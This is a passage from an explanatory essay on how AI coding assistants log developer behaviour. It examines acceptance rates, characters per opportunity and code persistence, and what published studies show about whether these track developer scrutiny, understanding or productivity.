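# Acceptance rates and code persistence as measures of developers' engagement with AI-written code

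## What coding assistants record, and what engagement can mean

An AI coding assistant is a program that writes code for a software developer, usually inside the developer's editor. Examples include GitHub Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code, and the completion tools built into JetBrains editors. These programs produce telemetry, which is a set of records of user actions sent automatically to the program's maker or to researchers. A typical record includes when a suggestion appeared, whether the developer accepted it, and sometimes whether the code was still in the file a few minutes later. Makers use the records to improve their tools, employers read summaries of them to decide whether the licences are worth the money, and researchers use them to study how people program with AI. The word "engagement" appears throughout this work with different meanings.

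### How the code arrives

Inline completion is the simplest way for AI-written code to enter a file. As the developer types, the assistant shows a proposed continuation in grey at the cursor, from the rest of a line to several lines. Pressing one key, usually Tab, inserts it, and typing something else dismisses it. VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025), a post by the team behind Microsoft's code editor, groups this grey "ghost text" with a newer variant, the next edit suggestion, which predicts where in the file the developer will want to make a change and proposes it there.

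Developers can also ask for code in a chat, in ordinary words ("make this function handle empty lists"). The assistant answers with a block of code, or edits the files itself and lets the developer keep or discard the changes. VS Code's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry* lists separate log events for accepting or rejecting all the changes to a file and for accepting or rejecting a single hunk, a run of neighbouring changed lines. GitHub counts a click on the chat panel's Copy button as an acceptance but doesn't count copying with Ctrl+C, so two developers who paste the same block into the same file can leave different records.

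A coding agent edits files and runs commands over many steps to carry out a request, possibly without anyone ever accepting a change. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* explains that agents do not follow a "suggest then accept" flow, and its sample record shows an agent adding 2,342 lines and deleting 947 with an acceptance count of zero. Other agents do log acceptances, but an acceptance need not involve a person. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the guide to Claude Code's telemetry, describes an event that records each decision to accept or reject the agent's use of a tool, such as one for editing files, and labels the decision's source. One label, "config", covers decisions the program made without asking the user, for example because a rule in the settings already allowed that kind of edit.

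### One suggestion, from pause to last check

Inline completion has the most regular log, and a single suggestion is enough to show how it works. In an invented example, Ana is writing code for a web shop. She types the first line of a function that adds sales tax to a price, then pauses.

| Time | Logged event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | opportunity | Ana pauses at the end of a line |
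| 0.1 s | request | the plugin sends the surrounding code to the model |
| 0.5 s | shown | two grey lines appear |
| 2.5 s | accepted | Ana presses Tab |
| 32.5 s | unchanged | both lines are as the model wrote them |
| 602.5 s | mostly unchanged | the tax rate is now a different number |

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) defined these events, apart from the request, for GitHub Copilot. An opportunity occurs when the editor and the plugin estimate that a completion might be welcome, which rules out the middle of a word, for instance. Ana cannot see most of what happens between the opportunity and the grey text. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a JetBrains system in which a small classifier determines whether to call the language model. The classifier uses features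 such as typing speed, and the editor collects 120 of these features at the start of every completion event. A second classifier can discard the suggestion after the model generates it.

To avoid new requests, VS Code first checks whether the developer is typing out the previous suggestion, then whether a stored suggestion fits, and then whether a request already running can be used. It builds a new prompt only if none of these applies. The number of requests can therefore differ widely from the number of suggestions shown on screen. Copilot's plugin also drops a request if the developer has moved on before the answer is ready.

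A "shown" event records what the program did, so it doesn't establish that anyone looked at the suggestion. Occasionally, these events have been logged when there was no suggestion to see. GitLab's *refactor(telemetry): Stop reporting show events for empty suggestions* corrected a plugin that had been logging empty server responses as suggestions shown to the user.

If Ana presses Tab two seconds after a suggestion appears in grey text, her time to accept is two seconds. The program later checks the file to see whether the code has persisted, which Copilot does at intervals from 30 seconds to ten minutes. Suppose Ana has changed the tax rate in the code by the last check. The record is the same whether she noticed that the model had guessed the rate wrong or the model had guessed right and the shop has since decided to sell in another country.

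Suppose that over a working morning Ana's editor logs 1,000 opportunities for a suggestion, shows 300 suggestions, and registers 90 acceptances, 60 of which are unchanged ten minutes later. Ziegler and colleagues call this narrowing a funnel, and many of the usual measures are ratios between the counts at two of its stages. The acceptance rate, for example, is accepted suggestions divided by suggestions shown, which here is 30 percent.

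Logs agree much less about what it means when a developer doesn't accept a suggestion than about what it means when they do. Microsoft's programming interface for VS Code distinguishes suggestions the developer rejected, which takes a deliberate act, from those the developer ignored. For ignored suggestions, it also reports whether the developer's typing departed from the suggested text. The Copilot data in *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) has only two outcomes, and continuing to type counts as a rejection. JetBrains counts cancellations (pressing Escape, clicking elsewhere, moving the cursor) separately because it considers them more likely to signal annoyance than continuing to type. The logging extension in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) records a rejection after 30 seconds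 without activity, even if the developer has only stopped to answer the phone.

Acceptance can also be partial or hard to classify. VS Code lets a developer accept a suggestion one word or one line at a time, and the industrial log behind *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) has a field for the share of the suggestion that was accepted. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built Clover, a completion tool for programming students that defines acceptance differently from Copilot. If a student presses Tab and deletes the code straight away, Clover records a rejection, whereas Copilot's log would record an acceptance that did not persist. If a student types the suggestion out letter by letter, Clover records a "slow accept", which a log based only on the Tab key would miss.

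### What the log leaves out

Mozannar and colleagues represent the log of a coding session as a list of entries $(t_i, A_i, P_i, S_i)$, which record the time, the action (shown, accepted or rejected), the prompt sent to the model, and the suggestion it returned. Ana's two seconds are the gap between two consecutive entries. In that gap she may have read both lines carefully, read the first and assumed the second, or been looking at the tax office's website on another screen and pressed Tab on her return. Mozannar and colleagues call what the programmer is doing and thinking between two entries the latent state, because the telemetry does not capture it.

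Richer logs give more evidence of engagement, but they can still miss whether a developer read or understood the code. Since April 2026, the interaction data that GitHub may use to train its models, from individual subscribers who have not opted out, include outputs the user accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, how the user moves between files, and any thumbs up or down. These are all keyboard or mouse actions, and reading doesn't require either. Scrolling back to a function is some evidence that a developer looked at it, but a developer can read two lines already on the screen without scrolling. Some researchers have used eye trackers to find out where programmers look, and others have recorded screens or asked programmers to think aloud, methods that Hutchison and colleagues describe as informative but hard to scale. Eye tracking still doesn't show whether a programmer understood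 the code. To find out whether Ana could explain her two lines, somebody has to ask her or give her a task she can do only if she understands them.

Employers who export telemetry to their own systems often have less information than this. The agent telemetry that GitHub lets them collect reasonably omits prompts and responses by default, because they may contain confidential code. A manager can then see that a developer accepted an edit but not what the edit was, and so cannot judge whether it deserved a second look.

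### Use, scrutiny and understanding

GitHub uses "engagement" to mean how deeply developers use Copilot once they have adopted it. Its guide measures this by how often they use Copilot and how many of its features they use, and sorts them into cohorts accordingly. Someone who asks Copilot questions every day but never applies its code can count as a "passive user", and a developer moves to a higher cohort by starting to use agents, whether or not they use them carefully. Anthropic offers organisations a leaderboard of the people who contribute most with Claude Code. These are reasonable measures for a company that wants to know whether people are using a tool it has paid for.

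Hutchison and colleagues use "critical engagement" to mean that a student evaluates a suggestion before accepting it. They could not tell this directly from ordinary logs, so Clover occasionally makes a suggestion that deliberately doesn't fit what the student is trying to do, such as a line that decreases a counter when the program needs to increase it. A student who accepts the line fails what the researchers call an attention check.

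Engagement can mean use, scrutiny or understanding. *Use* is how often and how much a developer works with the tool. *Scrutiny* is the reading and checking a developer gives a particular piece of code. *Understanding* is being able to explain the code, predict what it does and change it correctly. "Engagement" can cover all three because they often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

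Developers can use a coding assistant heavily without scrutinizing its code. A developer who accepts 200 suggestions a day and reads none of them will score high on any measure of adoption. If another developer studies one suggestion for a full minute, finds that it mishandles leap years, and presses Escape, the log records that careful review as a rejection.

A beginner can scrutinise code without understanding it. A student may read a dense line of pattern-matching code four times and still not know which strings it will match. Clover's planted errors can catch this student too. Someone who reads the counter line closely but does not know the symbol for lowering a counter will accept the line, and so fail a check on attention because they lack knowledge. An experienced programmer may understand code completely after almost no scrutiny. If the loop that appears in grey is the one she was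 about to type, she can recognise it in half a second and explain every part of it afterwards.

Developers who use an assistant heavily do not necessarily understand its code better than those who never use it. A senior engineer who never turns the assistant on but reviews what colleagues produce with it may understand more of the project's AI-written code than anyone else on the team, yet she does not appear in the usage statistics. A colleague who has an agent write a new internal tool every week ranks near the top, but cannot repair any of those tools when they break.

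Companies rely on clicks and counts because they cannot measure what they would like to know. Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub acknowledge that companies design commercial tools to raise productivity but cannot measure it directly. Mozannar and colleagues define the usefulness of a suggestion as the time it saves, conclude that they cannot feasibly compute this, and instead estimate the chance that the suggestion will be accepted. Acceptances are easy to record, and companies can collect them from every user whose telemetry is switched on.

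These measures are hard to interpret. GitHub's guide describes the acceptance rate as a sign of whether suggestions are "relevant and trusted", and treats a rising rate as good news. But trust gives a developer reason both to use a tool more and to check it less. The same run of quick Tab presses could come from a programmer who recognises each loop at a glance or from one who is rubber-stamping, accepting code without enough scrutiny to notice when it is wrong. Anyone interpreting a measure, from the acceptance rate to the lifetime of merged code, therefore has to ask whether it tracks use, scrutiny or understanding.

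## How the acceptance rate is calculated and what moves it

Ana's acceptance rate of 30 percent was the share of suggestions shown to her that she accepted. If her company had divided her 90 acceptances by the morning's 1,000 opportunities instead, it would have reported 9 percent. Neither figure accounts for length, although one press of Tab can insert a closing bracket or a whole function. Toolmakers have tried several ways to account for it, and their results differ so much that a rate means little unless the reader knows its numerator and denominator.

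### One session, six results

Suppose that in the afternoon Ana's editor registers 40 opportunities and shows her ten suggestions. Eight are single lines of 20 characters, and two are 20-line blocks of 600 characters each. She accepts four of the single lines, ignores the rest, and types another 320 characters herself. In the last column of the table, she accepts one of the blocks instead of the four lines, and everything else stays the same.

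| Measure | Four single lines accepted | One block accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted per suggestion shown | 4 / 10 = 40% | 1 / 10 = 10% |
| Accepted per line shown | 4 / 48 = 8.3% | 20 / 48 = 41.7% |
| Accepted per character shown | 80 / 1,360 = 5.9% | 600 / 1,360 = 44.1% |
| Accepted per opportunity | 4 / 40 = 10% | 1 / 40 = 2.5% |
| Characters per opportunity | 80 / 40 = 2 | 600 / 40 = 15 |
| Percentage of code written by AI | 80 / 400 = 20% | 600 / 920 = 65.2% |

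Ana looks four times as keen on the tool when she takes the single lines if we count suggestions, but more than seven times as keen when she takes the block if we count characters. She also has to check twenty lines after accepting the block with one keypress, yet under the usual rate it counts as a quarter of the activity of four one-liners. Sourcegraph's *Cody metrics*, a handbook page from another toolmaker, describes a compromise, a weighted acceptance rate in which longer accepted completions count for more.

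Codeium's *The Golden Metrics*, a 2024 post by the company that later renamed itself Windsurf, makes the case for characters per opportunity (CPO). Codeium counts an opportunity every time the user does something in the editor, such as typing or deleting a character, and breaks the measure into five factors:

$$\text{CPO} = \frac{\text{attempts}}{\text{opportunities}} \times \frac{\text{shown}}{\text{attempts}} \times \frac{\text{accepted}}{\text{shown}} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{accepted}} \times \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{tokens}}$$

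Tokens are the short runs of characters that a language model reads and writes. When the factors are multiplied, everything cancels except characters divided by opportunities. If Ana's assistant attempted 20 suggestions and showed ten, and each accepted line was five tokens of four characters, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 × 4 = 2, as in the table.

The acceptance rate is only the middle factor in CPO, so a company can raise it while CPO falls. When Codeium tested a model with 60 percent more weights, the acceptance rate rose by several percentage points, but CPO fell because the model was slower and developers more often kept typing before a suggestion could appear. An assistant that shows suggestions only when its confidence is very high also gets a good acceptance rate but contributes little code.

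Codeium's further claim that nobody can game CPO seems too strong, because characters count at the moment of acceptance. If Ana accepts the 600-character block and deletes all of it a minute later, her CPO is still 15. CPO also depends on how an opportunity is defined. Ziegler and colleagues left out moments such as the middle of a word, so the same acceptances give a higher CPO under their definition than under Codeium's.

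Percentage of code written is the measure the press reports most often, and companies compute it in very different ways. Codeium credits the AI only with code that survives to the commit. Codeium's *The Art of Analytics* gives the example of a five-line suggestion. If the developer changes or deletes three of the lines before committing, the AI is credited with two. Calculated this way, Codeium's figure was 44.6 percent. Its characters per opportunity (CPO) at the time was 1.27. If every opportunity were one typed character and nobody later edited the code, the AI's share would have been 1.27 / 2.27, or 56 percent. But people edit what they accept, and some code comes from other sources, such as the editor's older, non-AI completion.

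Meta's *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reported that AI's share of code was 8 percent for its internal tool, CodeCompose, calculated from the length of accepted suggestions and the number of characters developers typed, excluding large pastes. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, published by January 2026, gives 70 to 90 percent for code its own teams write "with Claude Code assistance". AI's share of new code has certainly grown, but the 8, 44.6 and 70–90 percent figures are not comparable measures of that growth.

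### Published rates

Published acceptance rates run from about 10 percent to about 66 percent. *IntelliCode Compose* (2020) reports the lowest, for a Microsoft completion tool built around a variant of GPT-2. Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024) report the highest in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, for a tool for Ansible, a language for automating the set-up of computer systems. Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues (2025), in *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo*, measured Copilot's rate at a business-data company where more than 400 developers use it. Some of the newest figures come from de Moor and colleagues at JetBrains, who also quote the early Copilot rate, and from *Diff Diffusion* (2026), in which ByteDance compared two models for suggesting edits.

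| Tool | Date | What the rate divides by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliCode Compose | published 2020 | completions displayed | 10% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2022 | completions shown | 27.5% |
| CodeCompose (Meta) | published 2023 | suggestions displayed for at least 750 ms | 22% |
| Ansible Lightspeed | April 2023 – May 2024 | multi-line tasks that returning users requested | 65.9% |
| Copilot at Zoominfo | Nov – Dec 2024 | suggestions shown | 33% |
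| Copilot at Zoominfo | Nov – Dec 2024 | lines shown | 20% |
| JetBrains cloud completion | published January 2026 | completions shown | 31% |
| ByteDance, two models | published October 2026 | "valid" displays of an edit | 23.8%, 24.0% |

The rates in the last column aren't comparable enough to rank the tools, although Ansible Lightspeed's is by far the highest. A Lightspeed user describes a task in ordinary words, presses Enter and waits for the tool to write the code, about six lines on average. Someone who has just asked for code is much more likely to want it than someone whose typing an assistant has interrupted. Sahoo and colleagues also included only the 3,910 of 10,696 users who came back on a later day, and people who found the suggestions useless had less reason to come back. They prefer a stricter rate of 49.1 percent, which leaves out suggestions that users went on to delete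 or largely rewrite.

IntelliCode Compose could offer a suggestion after every typed character. Measured over 150,000 requests, it did so 9.2 percent of the time, and users accepted 10 percent of the suggestions displayed. Multiplying the two rates gives one acceptance for roughly every 109 characters typed. Microsoft's researchers attributed part of the low rate to people's tendency to type a few more characters before accepting a suggestion they want. If the tool displays the suggestion again after each of those characters, the suggestion is displayed several times but accepted only once. The model is long obsolete, so the 10 percent rate is only of historical interest.

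Over the same 26 days, the same developers at Zoominfo accepted 33 percent of suggestions but only 20 percent of suggested lines, so the average acceptance added about 0.6 times as many lines as the average suggestion contained. They may have preferred short suggestions, or taken only the first part of long ones. Both are possible because, as Bakal and colleagues note, Copilot's rate counts a partial acceptance as a full one. Bakal and colleagues also define a team's rate as the average of its developers' individual rates, which can differ from the pooled rate, the team's total acceptances divided by its total suggestions. If one developer accepts 90 of 300 suggestions and another accepts 1 of 2, the pooled rate is about 30 percent, but the average of their rates is 40 percent.

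Bakal and colleagues note that their 33 percent acceptance rate is in line with figures from GitHub and Google, and ask why rates are so similar across companies and tools. Rates for suggestions that appear unprompted were mostly between 20 and 35 percent in 2022 and are still in that range in 2026, although the models have become much better, so the acceptance rate cannot be tracking model quality in any simple way. One plausible reason is that toolmakers have used the improvement to attempt more, offering longer blocks, edits away from the cursor, and suggestions at moments when they would once have offered none.

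Ratios can also stay nearly the same when volume changes. The two ByteDance models had almost identical acceptance rates and CPO (1.06 and 1.05), but developers using the faster model each accepted 9.6 percent more lines.

### What shifts the rate while scrutiny stays the same

Consider a developer who reads every suggestion with exactly the same care all year. Her acceptance rate can still move a long way.

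The acceptance rate varies with the programming language. At Zoominfo, rates ranged from about 14 to 32 percent across a dozen languages. TypeScript, Java and Python were near the top, and HTML, CSS, JSON and SQL were lower. Bakal and colleagues say they do not know why. A developer's acceptance rate may therefore fall when she switches from TypeScript to CSS, even if she trusts the assistant as much as before.

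Length has a less predictable effect. Windsurf's *Percentage of Code Written* warns that toolmakers can inflate acceptance rates with shorter, more frequent suggestions. This is plausible, since a short suggestion has fewer places to go wrong. But in a comparison by Sahoo and colleagues, Google's developers accepted 34 percent of their internal tool's multi-line completions and 25 percent of its single-line ones. This may be because a tool attempts a long completion only when its confidence is high. Length does reliably change how much code each acceptance represents. In *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024), Meta found that multi-line suggestions made up 16 percent of those displayed but 42 percent of the characters accepted.

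The acceptance rate also depends on when the assistant shows a suggestion. At JetBrains, only 31 percent of the completions the model generates reach the screen, and developers accept 31 percent of those. The acceptance rate is therefore 31 percent per completion shown but just under 10 percent per completion generated. A classifier that hides weaker suggestions is enough to raise the rate per completion shown.

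Companies disagree about which of the suggestions that reach the screen to count. Meta counted only those displayed for at least 750 milliseconds, which is sensible because nobody can judge a suggestion that flashes past. Suppose 60 of the 300 suggestions in Ana's morning vanished sooner than that because she was still typing. Excluding them raises her acceptance rate from 30 percent (90 of 300) to 37.5 percent (90 of 240). ByteDance discards short-lived suggestions only if the user rejected them, which can only push the rate up. Its rule would also keep a suggestion accepted in a fifth of a second, even though such a quick acceptance should raise doubts about whether the user scrutinized the code.

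Newer interfaces complicate the count further. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by teams at Microsoft, describes a model that can return several edits at once, such as renaming a parameter and updating each line that uses it. The editor stores the later edits and shows each one as soon as the developer accepts the previous one, so a single decision to rename a parameter can produce several quick acceptances. The team also stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing, and dismissals per user fell by 22.4 percent with the model unchanged. Microsoft had previously found that developers dismiss next edit suggestions more readily than ordinary completions at the cursor. A company that turns on next edit suggestions may therefore see its overall acceptance rate drop, even if each developer treats each kind of suggestion the same way as before.

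### Why past acceptances predict the next one

Two recent studies tried to predict, before a suggestion appeared, whether the developer would accept it. Both found that one of the best predictors was how often the developer had accepted earlier suggestions.

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, published in January 2026, used about 66,000 suggestions logged over six months from 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company. The researchers compared accepted with rejected suggestions on several dozen features, kept the features that differed clearly, and trained a small neural network on the earliest 80 percent of the log. The network correctly predicted the outcome for 97.3 percent of the remaining suggestions. However, the published scores imply that developers accepted only about one in ten of those suggestions, so a program that always predicted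 rejection would have been right about 90 percent of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, where such a program would be right 50 percent of the time, the network was right 92.2 percent of the time.

The researchers then removed one feature at a time. Removing the editor's version number reduced accuracy the most, by 7.4 percentage points. Removing the share of recent suggestions the developer had accepted reduced it by 6.5 points, the second-largest drop. The length of the suggestion, its similarity to the code before it and the time of day did not differ clearly between acceptances and rejections. The researchers point out that the log does not include the factor most likely to matter, which is whether the code matches what the developer intended.

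*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, from November 2025, is much smaller. Nine people at a research centre used the assistant regularly. The researchers trained a classifier on their typing speed, pauses, use of editor commands and record of acceptances in the current session, without looking at any code, and let it block requests that seemed unlikely to succeed. The session's acceptance ratio was the strongest predictor, which the researchers call a "momentum effect". Fast, unbroken typing went with fewer acceptances, and slow or halting typing with more. (That last result is hard to interpret. A pause gives a developer time to read, but developers also pause when they are stuck.)

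After the filter was added, the acceptance rate rose from 18.4 to 34.2 percent, mostly because blocked requests no longer counted in the denominator. The filter blocked 768 of 2,190 requests, and developers accepted 486 of the remaining 1,422 suggestions, or 22.2 percent of all requests. If they had still accepted 18.4 percent of all requests, and the filter had blocked only suggestions they would have rejected, the reported rate would have been about 28 percent. The smaller denominator can therefore account for about ten of the sixteen points. It cannot explain the other six, because removing suggestions does not by itself add acceptances. Developers may have been more receptive to suggestions when fewer interrupted them, or they may have had more suitable work in the later period. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so it cannot separate these explanations.

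"Momentum" suggests that one acceptance makes the next more likely. The same pattern appears, however, if people merely differ. Imagine that Ana accepts 40 percent of suggestions and her colleague Ben 10 percent, that each sees the same number, and that every decision is as independent as the toss of a weighted coin. In their pooled log, the chance of an acceptance straight after another acceptance is

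$$\frac{0.4^2 + 0.1^2}{0.4 + 0.1} = 0.34$$

After a rejection, the acceptance rate is only 0.22. The log appears to show momentum, although neither developer's choices depend on their previous ones. The pattern arises because an acceptance is more likely to have come from Ana, who accepts more often. Neither study separates stable differences between developers from real changes within one developer over time, and with only nine regular users, a few large differences would have a considerable effect on the results.

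Ana may accept more than Ben because she presses Tab out of habit, because her work suits the tool better, or because she trusts it more. The January study offers some evidence on each possibility. If developers accepted suggestions only out of habit, acceptance would stay steady when the suggestions got worse, but it was lower on newer versions of the editor. The company attributes this to its model having fallen behind changes in programming libraries, which made its suggestions less suited to current code. If that explanation is right, developers were noticing and responding. But the editor version may also reflect other differences, such as which teams upgraded first, so this is only modest evidence against habit.

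Acceptance varied by project as well as by developer, which supports the case for fit. Developers were more likely to accept suggestions in projects where earlier ones had been accepted. Removing the project's record lowered prediction accuracy by only 1.2 points, compared with 6.5 for the developer's record. But a developer's record already reflects the projects they work on, so this doesn't show that temperament matters more than the task. De Moor and colleagues examined by hand suggestions their classifiers had got wrong and concluded that accepting or rejecting was often a matter of personal preference.

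The January study favours trust as the explanation, describing a feedback loop in which satisfaction with the tool leads to continued engagement and trust. Its data support this less than one might expect. The hypothesis was that developers who rarely need to modify accepted code are probably more satisfied, and so more likely to accept the next suggestion, but neither the amount of modification nor the share of acceptances modified differed clearly between accepted and rejected suggestions. A cleaner test would show two groups the same suggestions, one group after a run of good suggestions and the other after a run of bad ones. If the good run raised acceptance of correct and incorrect code alike, trust would be replacing scrutiny, whereas a rise for correct code only would mean that developers were still checking.

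## Why acceptance came to be read as productivity

Toolmakers counted acceptances before anyone had shown how much an acceptance helped developers. They assumed that the more code a tool contributed, the more it helped. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub looked for evidence by asking developers whether Copilot made them productive and searching the logs for the measure that best matched their answers. Acceptance rate matched best, and later claims that acceptance measures productivity rely heavily on this result.

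### The 2022 survey

GitHub emailed 17,420 people who were trying Copilot in its free technical preview and had agreed to receive messages. Ziegler and colleagues could match 2,047 of the responses, from about 12 percent of the people emailed, with four weeks of usage logs. Respondents rated their agreement with twelve statements on a scale of 1 to 5. One statement was "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot". Others concerned finishing tasks faster, feeling less frustrated, or learning from the suggestions. The researchers averaged the twelve ratings into a single productivity score, partly because the answers were correlated.

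They then computed the correlation between this score and each of their usage measures. A correlation of 0 means that two quantities have no straight-line relationship, and 1 means that they rise together in an exact straight line. The acceptance rate had the highest correlation, at 0.24, compared with 0.22 for acceptances per opportunity, 0.21 for acceptances per hour and 0.16 for characters accepted per hour. Every measure of whether accepted code stayed in the file also had a lower correlation than the acceptance rate, some by a small margin and others by a large one.

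Differences in acceptance rate account for about 6 percent of the variation in the scores, which is the square of the correlation ($0.24^2 \approx 0.058$). If both quantities follow a bell curve, guessing that the respondent with the higher acceptance rate also has the higher score would be right for about 58 percent of pairs, against 50 percent for a coin toss. With nearly 1,800 developers in the calculation, the link is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it is weak, and Ziegler and colleagues themselves say that it leaves a considerable amount unexplained.

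The score also measures how productive developers felt, which the researchers call perceived productivity, rather than how much work they finished. The researchers chose it because counts of activity capture only part of what a developer does, and developers know a good deal about their own work. But someone who likes Copilot may both agree with flattering statements about it and accept more of its suggestions, so enthusiasm alone could produce some of the correlation.

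Ziegler and colleagues were surprised that the measures of persistence did not do better than plain acceptance. Their explanation is that a suggestion can be useful as a template. If Copilot offers Ana a loop with the right structure but two wrong variable names, she may accept it and fix the names, and it may help her more than a perfect line she was about to type anyway. In GitHub's *Research: How GitHub Copilot Helps Improve Developer Productivity* (2022), the Copilot team member who announced the study described missing the tool on a flight without internet, less for closing brackets than for whole patterns that needed only slight changes.

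They add a caveat that many later users of the number left out. A developer whose faulty Tab key accepts 80 percent of suggestions by accident would probably be no more productive for it. Acceptance is at best a sign of something useful, and it can occur when nothing useful is happening. A developer who presses Tab out of habit would leave much the same log.

### Evenings and weekends

The same study found that acceptance rates varied with the time of day and week. Copilot users in the United States accepted 21.2 percent of suggestions during weekday working hours (7 a.m. to 4 p.m. Pacific time), 23 percent outside those hours on weekdays, and 23.5 percent at weekends. Developers may check suggestions less carefully outside working hours, but the difference could also arise because different people program at those times, or because they are working on hobby projects that are easier to suggest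 code for.

To separate these explanations, Ziegler and colleagues predicted the acceptance rate from how concentrated a user's activity was in working hours, whether the suggestion appeared in working hours, and how usual that time was for the user. Whether the suggestion appeared in working hours made a difference of about 0.1 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. The user's habits mattered more. The predicted rate was 3.6 points lower for users whose activity was most concentrated in working hours than for those whose activity was least concentrated there, and it was up to 1.9 points higher at a user's usual times than at unusual ones.

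So developers who usually worked office hours tended to accept fewer suggestions when they worked late in the evening, the opposite of what we would expect if people were more lax then. Time of day therefore can't serve as a simple gauge of how lax people are. The result doesn't prove that these developers were reading more carefully at night, since they may have been doing unusual work, such as an urgent repair, where Copilot had less to offer.

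### From a feeling to an economic claim

GitHub announced the survey under a heading that said using Copilot "correlates with improved developer productivity". GitHub explained in the text below that the study compared usage with what developers reported, but left this qualification out of the heading. It also grouped users by how useful they said Copilot was and pointed to a "stark difference" in acceptance between the groups. Averages of large groups can differ visibly even when, as here, the relationship is a poor guide to any one person.

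*Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) went further. It found that developers accepted a growing share of Copilot's suggestions over several months and took this as a sign of growing productivity, citing survey research in which developers' statements about productivity were "closely tied" to acceptance. It concluded that the results were strong evidence of a large effect on productivity. A correlation of 0.24 is too weak to support that conclusion. Acceptance might rise because people learn to use the tool well, but it might also rise because the model improves or people get used to the tool and stop checking its suggestions.

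*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reports that researchers have not agreed on a standard productivity metric for work with AI, and lists acceptance rates among the measures in use, along with efficiency and self-reports. It also groups studies of measured gains with studies of perceived gains, treating them together as consistent evidence that the tools are associated with higher productivity.

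Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already run a more direct test in *The RealHumanEval*. They gave 243 participants, 80 percent of them computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short programming tasks as they could. They randomly assigned participants to work without AI, with inline completions or with a chat assistant, and used seven models of varying quality. Hidden tests checked whether each solution worked. Models with better benchmark scores helped participants finish tasks sooner. Acceptance rates and how often participants copied code from the chat correlated with how helpful they thought the model was, but not necessarily with how well they performed.

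This is the same pattern that Ziegler and colleagues found, with the addition of the performance measure their study lacked. The study was a fair test of whether acceptance tracks performance, and acceptance did not reliably do so. But the tasks were short and the models are now old, so it would be rash to assume that it never does.

### More pull requests, and more failed builds

Companies care about delivered work, which they usually count in pull requests. GitHub ran a randomized trial at the consultancy Accenture, giving Copilot to some developers and not to others. GitHub's *Research: Quantifying GitHub Copilot's Impact in the Enterprise with Accenture* reports 8.69 percent more pull requests, a 15 percent higher rate of merging them, and 84 percent more successful builds (a build turns source code into a program that can run). Developers accepted around 30 percent of suggestions. The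 post gives no sample size or margin of error. It also doesn't report whether the developers who accepted more suggestions delivered more work, so readers have to infer any connection between acceptance and output.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed what appears to be the same Accenture trial, together with experiments at Microsoft and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave a random subset of developers access to Copilot, or earlier access than their colleagues. Many of those developers never tried it, so the researchers compared the full randomly assigned groups and scaled up the difference to estimate the effect on those who did. Across 4,867 developers, they estimate that Copilot raised completed pull requests by 26 percent, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a plausible range of roughly 6 to 46 percent.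 They add in the abstract of the journal version that results vary across the experiments.

In the Accenture trial alone, which had 320 developers, the estimated rise in pull requests was 18 percent with a standard error of 19, so the trial could not show that Copilot affected the number of pull requests. Builds rose by 92 percent, but the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17 percent. GitHub presents the rise in successful builds as a sign of quality, but these figures suggest that failed builds rose by a larger percentage. Before the trial, about 51 of every 100 builds in the control group succeeded. If the two estimated changes are applied to that starting point, 100 builds with 51 successes and 49 failures become 192 builds with about 81 successes and 111 failures.

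Cui and colleagues raise the possible explanation that developers may accept a suggestion and then build the program to find out whether it works. They consider the evidence for this weak and limited to Accenture. At Microsoft, the build success rate hardly changed, and reviewers approved pull requests somewhat more often.

The Microsoft data also allow a comparison between acceptance and gains in output. Cui and colleagues split the developers at the median on several measures, including time at the company and previous output.

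| Microsoft developers | Suggestions accepted | Estimated rise in pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter time at the company | 25.4% | 39% |
| Longer time at the company | 24.3% | 13% |
| Junior level | 25.2% | 40% |
| Senior level | 24.7% | 7% |
| Lower previous output | 25.9% | 33% |
| Higher previous output | 24.2% | 24% |

In every pair, the group that accepted more also had the larger estimated gain, which supports using acceptance as a measure of productivity. But larger differences in acceptance don't consistently go with larger differences in gain. Junior and senior developers differ by only half a point in acceptance but by 33 points in estimated gain, and the pair with the widest gap in acceptance has the narrowest gap in estimated gain. The estimated gains are noisy, and none of the differences between them is statistically significant. The only statistically significant difference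 in acceptance is that developers who had produced less before the experiment accepted more.

That last result is a reason for caution about ranking staff by acceptance rate. When a tool helps weaker performers most, developers with high acceptance rates can improve a lot and still produce less than their colleagues. The rate might therefore help identify who benefits from Copilot but mislead about who is productive. These data don't explain why less productive developers accept more suggestions. They may have more to gain from a decent suggestion or be worse at spotting a bad one.

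### Accepted, satisfied and slower

Pull request counts are also a weak measure of productivity, because a developer can split the same work into more pull requests. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by fixing the tasks in advance and measuring how long they took. The researchers, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. Most developers used Cursor, an editor with a built-in coding agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

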